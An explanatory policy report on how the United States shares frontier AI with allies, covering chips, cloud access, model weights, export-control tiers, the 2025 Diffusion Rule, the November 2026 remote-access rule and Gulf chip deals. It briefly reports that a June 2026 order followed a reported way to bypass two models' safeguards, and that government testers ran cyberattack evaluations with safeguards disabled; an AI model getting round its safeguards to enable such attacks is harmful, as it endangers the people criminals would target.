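# Sharing frontier AI with allies and its effects on joint safety standards

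## What a country shares when it shares frontier AI

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 they include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. American and Chinese companies make nearly all of them. Most other countries, including close US allies, get their frontier AI from abroad by buying foreign chips, renting time on foreign computers, or sending questions to models that run on a foreign company's servers. The country whose companies make the chips or models is the supplier, and a country that relies on them is a recipient.

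The US government can block chip sales, and in June 2026 it showed that it can also cut off foreigners' access to a finished model. Governments are also working out how companies should test frontier models and prevent them from causing serious harm, and British and American government testers already examine some models together. A supplier of chips or models can link access to safety by requiring recipients to meet certain standards.

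### Training a model and running it

A model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy of the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

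Training sets the numbers, or weights, in a model. Thousands of specialised chips work through huge amounts of data and adjust the weights a little at each step until the model performs well. Running the model, called inference, uses the weights to answer requests without changing them. Both jobs need compute, the computing power of chips in data centres. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and training, with research counted together with training, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI and two Chinese developers each used most of their research compute for work other than final training runs. At the frontier, much of it goes to experiments that test which ideas still work at large scale.

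### Why so few companies make frontier models

The main barrier is money. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion before it opens, and OpenAI was already using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The biggest American technology companies will together spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts at about 2 percent of US GDP.

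In a serious national effort, a South Korean consortium led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a model with 519 billion weights, on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips over about 73 days. OpenAI's compute for all purposes at the end of 2025 equalled roughly 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, the H200's close predecessor. The consortium therefore used around a thousandth of the hardware OpenAI had.

The usual figure for the resulting concentration comes from *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government AI projects that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, first published in April 2026. It puts 90 percent of the computing power for developing and deploying frontier AI in the United States and China, based on data from June 2025, and attributes virtually all top-ranked models to companies from those two countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, from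 October 2026, gives a slightly lower total, estimating that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The older figure measures the performance of computing clusters and the newer one is based on customs records of chips, so the difference is not good evidence that compute is spreading.

Ownership is more lopsided than location. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and Chinese companies own just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, which may be as much as a third of China's true total, and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. By any of these counts, the rest of the world hosts between a tenth and a fifth of the chips, and American companies run some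 of those.

### How export controls work

An export control is a law that bars sellers from sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad without a government licence for that transaction. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on most commercial technology. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that the regulations cover American items anywhere in the world, so a chip stays under US rules after its first buyer resells it. A covered item needs a licence only when a further rule requires one, typically because of the item, the destination, the buyer or the use. Published information and software fall outside the regulations. BIS normally changes its requirements by issuing a rule, but it can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by sending it an "is informed"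 letter.

An export in this legal sense need not cross a border. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, anyone who releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in California shows the controlled design of a chip to a French colleague on a work visa, the engineer has exported the design to France. The rule would not apply if the colleague were a US permanent resident, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide from an American national laboratory, lists reading plans, conversation and hands-on training among the ways to release technology.

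### Six things a supplier can share

"Sharing AI" with an ally can mean any of six things, which differ in how much the ally can do with them and how easily it can lose them.

Chips are the most tangible thing a country shares. A recipient that owns chips can train and run whatever models it likes, including ones the supplier has never seen. The supplier cannot take the chips back, but it can refuse the next order and restrict how the owner uses the chips already delivered. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies even when chips stay in the same country and only their use changes. The manufacturer chooses its customers, and the government decides which sales need a licence. The manufacturer is often Nvidia, which supplies chips to 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in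 the CNAS index.

Rented compute gives a recipient much of the same freedom without the hardware. Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all their compute from cloud companies, so renting does not prevent a company from building a frontier model. But the supplier's company or government can end the access without the recipient's consent. The company can do so because it runs the machines. The US government's legal power to do so was in doubt until recently. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, noted that controls on selling chips to China did not clearly cover the same chips when Chinese customers rented them through the cloud. A statement from Senator McCormick's office (2025) said that BIS had no authority to require a licence for such rentals. The November 2026 rule restricts rental by controlling chip sales. A seller now needs a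 licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

A recipient country can host a data centre without fully controlling it. Abu Dhabi's "sovereign AI cloud" is in Abu Dhabi, but Oracle operates it and Nvidia made the chips. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) argues that the recipient decides how to configure a system and what rules govern its use, while the underlying chips, models and cloud platforms remain American or under American control.

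Once a country has a copy of a model's weights, nobody can withdraw it. With enough chips, the recipient can run the model at home, retrain it on local data, and weaken or remove the safeguards the developer trained into it. Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Of the 25 government-backed model projects in the CNAS index that disclose which open-weight model they started from, 14 use Meta's Llama. It is mainly the company that decides whether to publish weights. In January 2025, the US government added unpublished weights above a certain size of training run to its control list, as part of a rule that sorted countries into tiers, but it never enforced the rule and formally removed the category in November 2026. A recipient that relies on open weights still depends on the supplier for the next version, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could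 restrict future Chinese models just as Washington has restricted American ones.

Most people and governments use frontier AI over the internet, with the model running on servers the developer owns or rents. A recipient can build businesses and public services on this access without owning chips, but it never holds the weights, so the access can stop within hours. This happened in June 2026, when the Commerce Department issued an order against foreign use of two Anthropic models. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Normally the company decides who may use a model and on what terms. The government's power to overrule it under export law is less certain than the June order might suggest. American regulators have not traditionally treated a foreigner's use of online software as an export, and Rozenshtein thinks it "far from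 clear" that using a model remotely is one.

Evaluator access lets an outsider examine a model, often before its release and sometimes with its safeguards off. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the two governments' model testers, had such access for a joint assessment in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the testers compared Kimi K3 with leading American models whose system-level safeguards they had disabled. On a test built from 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software, the most capable closed models managed the most severe kind of attack about 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. An ordinary customer could not easily have learned this about the American models, because their safeguards are meant to block such requests. Evaluator access gives the recipient knowledge of the risk but no right to use the model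 for anything besides testing. The developer can deny the tester access to its next model but cannot take back what the tester has learned. A foreign tester needs the developer's cooperation because the developer holds the weights, and the developer's government may also have a say.

Know-how is the hardest of the six to see and perhaps the hardest to control. It includes which training methods work, which ones fail, and how to keep a vast number of chips working on one job. It can save a great deal of compute because, according to Epoch AI, a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas succeed and skip many of the experiments. A government cannot take know-how back once people have learned it. Companies guard it through secrecy and hiring, and the government can add a licence requirement through the deemed-export rule, but much of it still spreads abroad through research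 papers and rumours. Tight control can also hurt the supplier. Rozenshtein points out that controls on Anthropic's weights could lock out some of the company's own foreign researchers, including people it would need to fix the fault that worried the government.

### Security conditions and safety standards

A supplier can attach conditions to what it shares for two different purposes. One kind, a security condition, is meant to stop theft, diversion to a third country, or use by an adversary. The November 2026 rule on data centres is purely a security condition. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent buyers from getting round existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries. The rule concerns who ends up with the compute, not whether anyone has tested the models that run on it.

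A safety standard is a requirement for how a company tests, limits, monitors or reports on a model to prevent serious harm. For example, a presidential order in June 2026 created a standing process for the US government to review frontier models before they are released to any customer, foreign or American.

Some measures address both security and safety. The order against Anthropic's two models that same month took the form of a security condition, a licence requirement for foreign users. But the trigger was reportedly a way to bypass the models' safeguards, which American and foreign criminals alike could use. When international access to the more widely used model resumed on 1 July, it came with tighter safeguards.

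Security conditions and safety standards are different things, though much official language about "trusted" partners conflates them. A recipient could meet every security condition, guarding its data centres perfectly and turning away every Chinese customer, and still meet no safety standard because it trains a dangerous model that no outsider ever examines. Conversely, a company might test an open-weight model with great care and then publish it for every adversary to download.

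A supplier that wants its allies to adopt safety standards has leverage if refusing would leave them worse off than accepting. How much leverage it has depends on what it shares, since it can threaten to cut off online access immediately but cannot credibly threaten to take back weights. Leverage also gives the recipient a reason to find another supplier or build its own system. Woodward and Rogoyski write of the June order, "Coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it." Once a country has left, its old supplier can no longer pressure it to keep a common standard, though the country may still choose to. This leaves open whether dependence on one country's models strengthens or weakens the safety standards that allies share.

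## Country tiers for chips and computing power

Governments can control exports in three basic ways. Under a blanket ban, officials refuse every sale of an item to a given country. Under case-by-case licensing, they judge each application on facts such as who is buying, how much and for what purpose. Under a tier rule, they sort countries into groups in advance, and a buyer's group largely determines how much it can get and on what terms. Tiers help buyers know what to expect before they place an order, but they also publicly rank the countries friendly to the supplier.

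US policy on AI chips has mixed the three. For years, applications to sell the best chips to Chinese buyers faced a presumption of denial, meaning officials refused a licence unless the applicant gave a strong reason to grant it. In January 2026, BIS (2026) moved chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review for China, provided the seller meets certain conditions. The most ambitious tier rule came a year earlier, a week before President Biden left office. It covered the whole world, but the US government never enforced it.

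### The three groups of January 2025

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for advanced chips going to any country, with some exceptions.

The favoured tier held 18 allies and partners: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland in Europe, plus Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Under BIS's two criteria, the government had to have measures against diversion, and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to advance the security interests it shared with the United States. Companies from these countries could buy chips without a licence once they had certified that, without permission, they would not pass the chips to a company from outside the group, supply a prohibited user,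 or rent an outsider enough compute to train a model above the rule's threshold for weights.

Eligibility depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where its data centre was located. A company headquartered in Poland could not have used the German exception to build a data centre in Germany.

Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, were in the bottom tier. The strict rules for them did not change.

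All other countries were in the middle tier, including Poland, Israel, India, Brazil and Singapore. A buyer there could receive a small quantity of chips each year without a licence if the exporter notified BIS. Larger orders needed a licence, with a presumption of approval until the country reached its cap of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027. After that, officials would refuse. A government could get its country's cap raised by up to 100 percent by giving Washington assurances about protecting the chips. The regulations listed countries that had done so separately, and that list is empty in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), a copy of the regulations from July 2025. The government had stopped enforcing the rule by then, so countries had little reason to seek a higher cap.

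### Trusted operators

The caps applied to ordinary licences. A company that wanted to build large data centres could instead apply for one of two kinds of "validated end user" status, which were for operators that BIS and other agencies had vetted in advance.

Companies from the United States and the 18 favoured countries could seek universal status, a single authorisation to build almost anywhere outside the bottom tier. In return, they could put no more than 25 percent of their computing power outside the favoured group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips could therefore have put up to 500,000 of them abroad, including up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of these, such as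 Poland.

Companies from middle-tier countries could seek national status, which gave each company a quota in each country. The quota grew from 633,000,000 TPP in early 2025 to 5,064,000,000 TPP in 2027. BIS set these figures to keep the companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. These companies' chips did not count against the country's cap.

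Both kinds of operator took on security duties. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* calls for a credible plan or a track record in physical, cyber and personnel security. In the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, the application must include plans for cybersecurity, logging and monitoring, handling incidents and keeping certain Chinese equipment out of the data centre, and must describe how much compute each intended use requires. An operator with universal status had to tell the government 180 days before it first brought chips to a new data centre, and BIS also wanted 60 days' notice before the operator moved chips between countries.

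These provisions made it easier for a middle-tier country to host American-owned chips than to buy its own. BIS counted only licensed chips against the national cap, so one large American company could have installed more computing power in Poland than all Polish buyers without trusted status combined could have imported under license.

### What the limits mean in chips

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's fastest version of the H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Using 16-bit numbers halves the speed and doubles the length, which gives the same answer. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero, but the export rules do not count that. BIS seems to have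 used the H100 as its unit when setting quarterly quotas for national operators. Every quota is an exact multiple of 15,825, about the TPP of one H100, starting with 40,000 chips.

| Limit | TPP | H100 chips, about |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre threshold, November 2026 | 12,000,000 | 758 |
| Licence-free quantity, per buyer per year, 2025 rule | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Cap per middle-tier country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
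| The same cap, doubled for assurances | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| National operator's quota per country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| National operator's quota per country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

Newer chips use up the allowance faster. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the country cap would cover about 22,000 B200s, and the November 2026 threshold would cover only 333.

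The cap of 50,000 H100s is about 3 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But the South Korean consortium behind A.X K1 trained its model on at most 1,536 H200s, which have the same TPP as H100s. A middle-tier company could have bought that many in one year without a licence. It would have been some time before the cap constrained a country with similar ambitions.

The cap was also too high to stop a determined country from training a model that the rule itself defined as dangerous, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. If one buyer gathered all 50,000 chips in one place and ran them at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, a reasonable figure for a well-run training job, the cluster would perform about 2 × 10^19 operations per second and pass 10^26 in 58 days. A cluster at the November 2026 threshold would need more than ten years. BIS relied on the country's chips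 being spread among many buyers, and on a second control that applied to the finished model.

### The control on weights

The rule added an entry to the US control list, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sending such weights abroad would require a licence, with a presumption of denial for everyone outside the favoured tier. Companies from the favoured countries could receive and store them, even at sites in the middle tier, if they met additional security requirements. BIS justified the strict controls on the grounds that anyone can copy weights with ordinary computers, and that after a single theft it would be hard to stop them from spreading around the world.

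The entry also covered models that no American had worked on. If a French company had trained a model above the threshold on American-designed chips, the weights would have been subject to US rules, and the company would have needed the US government's permission to give them to a Brazilian customer. For an ally hoping to build its own frontier model, this was arguably more intrusive than the chip caps, though an ally in the favoured tier was less likely to complain.

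BIS put no new restriction on using a model over the internet, the kind of access that the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models would interrupt. It exempted foreign staff of American and favoured-tier companies from the deemed-export rule for these weights, which avoided the problem Rozenshtein raises about locking out a developer's own researchers. It also exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open one, because there would be little reason to steal a model when one at least as good could be downloaded for free.

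The 10^26 threshold is outdated. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. If Anthropic counts operations as the rule did, including later fine-tuning, the control would have missed most of a leading developer's models that year. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high, so a regulator relying on outside estimates might not have noticed.

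BIS justified its compute threshold by calling training compute a reasonable proxy for performance, citing a consensus that more compute gives better results "given a fixed model architecture". But developers change their architectures and training methods all the time, and Kaplan credits such algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities. The threshold would rise as open models improved, releasing more closed models from control, but nothing in the rule would lower it when developers needed less compute for the same performance. BIS did say it would consider better measures as they became available.

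### Earlier tiers, for earlier computers

The United States had faced a similar problem with supercomputer exports, and its allies had more say in the rules then. From 1949 until 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and later Australia coordinated their controls on sales to the Soviet bloc through COCOM, an informal committee based in Paris. Its members kept common lists of restricted goods, and an exception needed every member's consent.

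In the 1980s the United States and Japan, which made nearly all the world's supercomputers, agreed on safeguards for selling them to other countries. Depending on the buyer, these could include guards, usage logs, limits on remote access and inspections by the manufacturer's staff. The main fear was that a buyer would use the machine to design nuclear weapons. When India wanted a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, the United States approved a less powerful model than India had asked for and attached conditions to its use. In 1988 India set up a national centre to build its own machines, and it unveiled the first, the PARAM 8000, in 1991.

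The Clinton administration replaced much of this with four country tiers in October 1995. It measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Western Europe, Japan and a few others made up the first tier and could buy any computer without a licence. The second tier, which included Poland and South Korea, needed a licence for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. For the third tier, which included China, India, Russia and Israel, the threshold was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. The fourth tier faced a near-embargo.

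The thresholds did not last, because ordinary commercial machines kept overtaking them and buyers could link several small computers into a powerful one. By early 2002 the US government had raised the third tier's threshold to 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the 1995 civilian threshold, and in 2006 it stopped using MTOPS. Countries also moved between tiers. Poland rose to the first tier in 1999, the year it joined NATO.

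The older MTOPS thresholds came to cover too many computers as hardware improved and office servers matched earlier supercomputers, while the 10^26 threshold came to cover too few models because developers needed less computing for the same result. Officials can correct an overly broad threshold fairly easily, since manufacturers complain when it blocks the sale of ordinary goods, but a developer whose powerful new model falls just under a threshold has no reason to tell them.

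### The case for the rule and the allies' objections

BIS argued for the tiers roughly as follows. The most capable models could help people build weapons or mount cyberattacks. Training one takes a large cluster of advanced chips, and running one takes its weights. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in places with looser rules. The United States should therefore allow the largest clusters and the best models' weights only where diversion was unlikely, and encourage everyone else to improve their security by offering the prospect of more chips. Publishing three years of quotas would let industry plan.

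The premise about diversion is sound for the middle tier as a whole but much weaker for some of its members. Ten EU countries were in the favoured tier and 17 were not. Poland, which held the rotating presidency of the EU Council that month, pressed for a change. Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, responded on the day of the announcement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Goods also move without customs checks between Poland and Germany, which was in the favoured tier. A smuggler who could get chips into one country could easily get them to the other, so any risk this created for Poland applied to Germany as well.

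The ranking was also awkward for Israel, where Nvidia has its largest research operation outside the United States. BIS was proposing to limit chip exports to a country whose engineers help design Nvidia's hardware.

The cap far exceeded what most of these countries had built, so their objections were probably less about the number of chips in 2025 than about status and future growth. A Polish or Israeli company planning a large data centre had to tell investors that its growth depended on a foreign quota, while a competitor in Spain did not. Good behaviour would earn a country a doubled cap, but not a place among the 18. When the Trump administration abandoned the rule, it made the same complaint about status, saying the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to a second tier.

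### From non-enforcement to the rule of November 2026

The Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement.

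Neither the formal repeal nor the replacement came for a long time. BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to the federal rulemaking blog Chemical Facility Security News (*BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The old rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in the middle of the year, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026). For 18 months, published US law ranked the country's allies in a way that its government had disowned. Morrison Foerster note that companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied, since some of them restated older guidance.

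The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the entry for weights. It kept both an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US jurisdiction over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

Its main addition concerns remote access. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the earlier gap in the rules on rented chips to a 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the agency's regulations. BIS confirmed this in 2014.

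The rule newly requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from Macau or arms-embargoed countries. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the requirement by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several connected sites. Data centres that already exceeded the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

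The rule also brings back a form of country tiers. It restores the earlier licence requirements for countries that the United States lists for security concerns, missile proliferation or arms embargoes, including the Gulf states with negotiated chip deals. It also adds five countries by name, citing the risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Poland and Israel are not among them. All five were in the middle tier in 2025 and had a published quota, but their companies now depend on licence decisions.

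Morrison Foerster explains that sales in the five countries to buyers with a US headquarters or parent need no licence under this provision, though the seller must report them. An American cloud provider can therefore equip a data centre in Johor with chips while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence decision. Two administrations that disagreed on most other chip policy both made it easier for these countries to rent computing power from American companies than to own the chips.

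Who wrote the rule may also matter to allies. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". A foreign government that has spent years building a relationship with BIS, the licensing agency, cannot assume that BIS will draft the next set of terms.

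### Safety in the tier rules

In the Diffusion Rule, BIS cited safety mainly as a reason for going slowly. It claimed that a staged release would, among other benefits, allow time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop "safety mitigations" before the weights and the largest clusters spread. It also worried that anyone holding the weights could more easily remove a model's safeguards. BIS argued for leaving open-weight models unrestricted partly on safety grounds too, because independent researchers need access to the weights to study the models.

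The resale certificates, guards, staff vetting, logs and bans on Chinese equipment that the rule required of buyers and operators were all security conditions, and none of them required anyone to test a model. The only role of the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, was to help determine which open-weight model was the most capable, so that exporters knew which closed models were exempt. The delay could have made models safer if developers or governments had used the time for testing, but the rule did not require them to.

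Two of the operators' duties come closer to safety standards. The requirement to explain how much compute each use needs would have given the government some warning of a large training run abroad, information a safety regulator would want. CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy of *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows that applicants also needed a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan to do so. That condition concerns how people use the computers, and it shows that BIS was willing to ask operators for more than physical security.

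BIS could have asked for model testing in the same way. A company seeking trusted status already had to submit plans for review by several agencies, and it could gain access to hundreds of thousands of chips. The application could also have required anyone who trained a model above a certain capability in the data centre to have it evaluated, which would have made the rule's largest chip quotas an incentive for safety. The 1980s safeguards offer no precedent for such a clause, because a weather computer did not need testing for what it might do by itself. The November 2026 rule did not add one. It also deleted the control on weights, the part of the tier system most closely related to what a model could do, and kept the parts that concern who gets the chips.

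## Computing power through negotiated deals

In a negotiated deal for chips, a country and its supplier agree on terms that apply to nobody else. Under the Diffusion Rule's published tiers, by contrast, buyers in Warsaw and Delhi had the same quota and could look it up. In a deal, the two sides settle how many chips the recipient gets, who runs them and what the supplier receives in return, and outsiders may learn only what the negotiators choose to announce. Companies as well as governments make such deals, though the seller may still need an export licence.

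A published rule can also lead to negotiation. According to press reports summarised in Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), the draft rule that BIS withdrew in March 2026 would have sorted buyers by order size. Orders of fewer than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have faced the lightest rules, and larger orders would have needed advance approval. For orders of more than 200,000, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances and make a "matching investment" in American AI. A White House official disowned the draft, but the United Arab Emirates had already accepted much the same terms.

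### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order on 23 July 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* lists the programme's aims as strengthening ties with allies, spreading American standards and reducing global reliance on adversaries' systems. The programme promotes "full-stack" packages, which contain everything a buyer needs to use AI.

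In *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), the Commerce Department's International Trade Administration required each package to cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data preparation, models, security, and applications for a field such as healthcare. Companies had from 1 April to 30 June 2026 to form consortia, each led by an American company, and apply. No member, subcontractor or local partner could come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

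Commerce presumed that a package's hardware was American enough if manufacturing in the United States accounted for at least 51 percent of its value. That may be hard to achieve, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of Nvidia's best chips in Taiwan, but Commerce could accept less. Americans also had to own at least 51 percent of the company behind a closed model. A foreign developer's open-weight model could qualify if an American-controlled company deployed and supported it, unless the developer was Chinese. A consortium could therefore build on a French open-weight model but not on the Chinese model Kimi K3, regardless of how either performed in testing.

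The programme made one concession to allies with their own AI companies. In exceptional cases, a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" could supply the model or most of the hardware, but only for its home country. For example, a French developer could provide a closed model in a package for France but not in one for Germany.

Commerce consults the State, War and Energy Departments and the White House science office before deciding whether a package serves the national interest. American diplomats then offer the chosen packages to foreign governments as a menu. A consortium with a package on the menu may get introductions to foreign officials, priority in export licence reviews and referrals to federal lenders. Commerce guarantees neither a licence nor a loan, and the buyer must still negotiate its own contract, so being selected does not reserve any chips.

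Consortia submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). That was three times as many as the Commerce Department had expected, an official said in IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), and officials warned that they were short of staff. Commerce had aimed to decide within 60 days of finding an application complete, or by about mid-September for the last applicants. It named the first 33 consortia on 16 November, Stan reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence".

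Salesforce, a business software company, leads one of the 33. Its package runs on Salesforce's cloud system, uses its subsidiary Informatica to manage data, and offers AI agents based on models from Salesforce and other companies. A foreign ministry that bought it would get working software but might not own any chips. Commerce set 30 November as the opening date for "on-demand" applications, in which companies can team up for a single deal without covering all five layers.

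### The Gulf agreements

The largest government deals for chips are with the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which were all in the middle tier in January 2025. They have plenty of the energy, land and capital that data centres need.

In May 2025 the UAE reached a preliminary agreement to buy 500,000 Nvidia chips a year through 2027, according to Bean, in *Trump’s Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*. Some of the chips would go to the Emirati company G42 and some to data centres that Microsoft and Oracle operate. One year's purchases would be at least ten times the 50,000 H100s that the Diffusion Rule's country cap allowed over three years.

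Approvals came more slowly. In November 2025, Commerce authorised exports equivalent to as many as 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to two companies, one in the UAE and one in Saudi Arabia. Even if all of them had gone to the UAE, they would have made up only 7 percent of a year's purchases under the preliminary agreement. Microsoft said the same month that it had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE, or fewer than 7,000 H100s by TPP. Governments tend to announce promises and approvals but not deliveries, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the hardware has arrived.

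For its part, the UAE accepted American security conditions, including the removal of equipment made by China's Huawei, and pledged to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over a decade, according to Fudan University. In July 2026, BIS moved the country into a group of favoured destinations, mainly NATO members and other allies. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE government and approved companies would no longer need licences for AI chips. The approved companies include G42, its cloud business Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. BIS also promised to "favorably review" applications to supply MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm.

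The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* cautions that the rule mostly gives the UAE access to more licence exceptions and leaves the underlying controls in place. On chips, however, Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) says that specific parties can receive certain products without a licence or an exception. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes chip access as limited to approved entities, so an Emirati start-up that BIS has not approved gains little.

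Core42's chief executive said the upgrade would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*), but he has an obvious interest in saying so. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the administration would no longer have room for internal debate about the Emirati companies. Every licence application had given American officials a chance to ask for another condition, and BIS gave up that chance for the companies on its list. BIS did keep a harsher option, and in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) it threatens to downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion of its new rule.

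Saudi Arabia has received less than the UAE. In 2025 its AI company Humain agreed to buy Blackwell chips from Nvidia and signed a $10 billion collaboration with the chipmaker AMD. The kingdom was included in the November 2025 approval but is not in the UAE's new export group. That same month, American officials announced $20 billion in commercial deals with Saudi Arabia, according to the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases*.

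The limits on cooperation with China are mostly secret. In mid-2025 Bean could only assume that the Emirati and Saudi deals included such limits, and the removal of Huawei equipment is still the clearest example. BIS's November 2026 rule on renting compute to Chinese companies may matter more because it is public and applies to data centres abroad generally.

The newest deal is with Qatar. The U.S. Department of Commerce will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). QAI, Qatar's national AI company, may receive up to 100,000 of them. The other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar.

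Commerce did not say which chips it meant. If QAI bought 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, it would stay within the 2027 quota that the Diffusion Rule offered a vetted company from a middle-tier country, but the same number of chips twice as powerful would put it about 40 percent over. Unlike the Diffusion Rule's quotas, a limit on the number of chips lets the recipient's computing power grow with each new generation of chips.

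### Pax Silica and the technology memoranda

The United States also has looser agreements, without chip quotas, with its allies. Pax Silica is an American-led group concerned with the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. Its first signatories, in December 2025, included Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia, Israel and Singapore. Qatar, the UAE and India joined early in 2026. In August the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, as PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reported.

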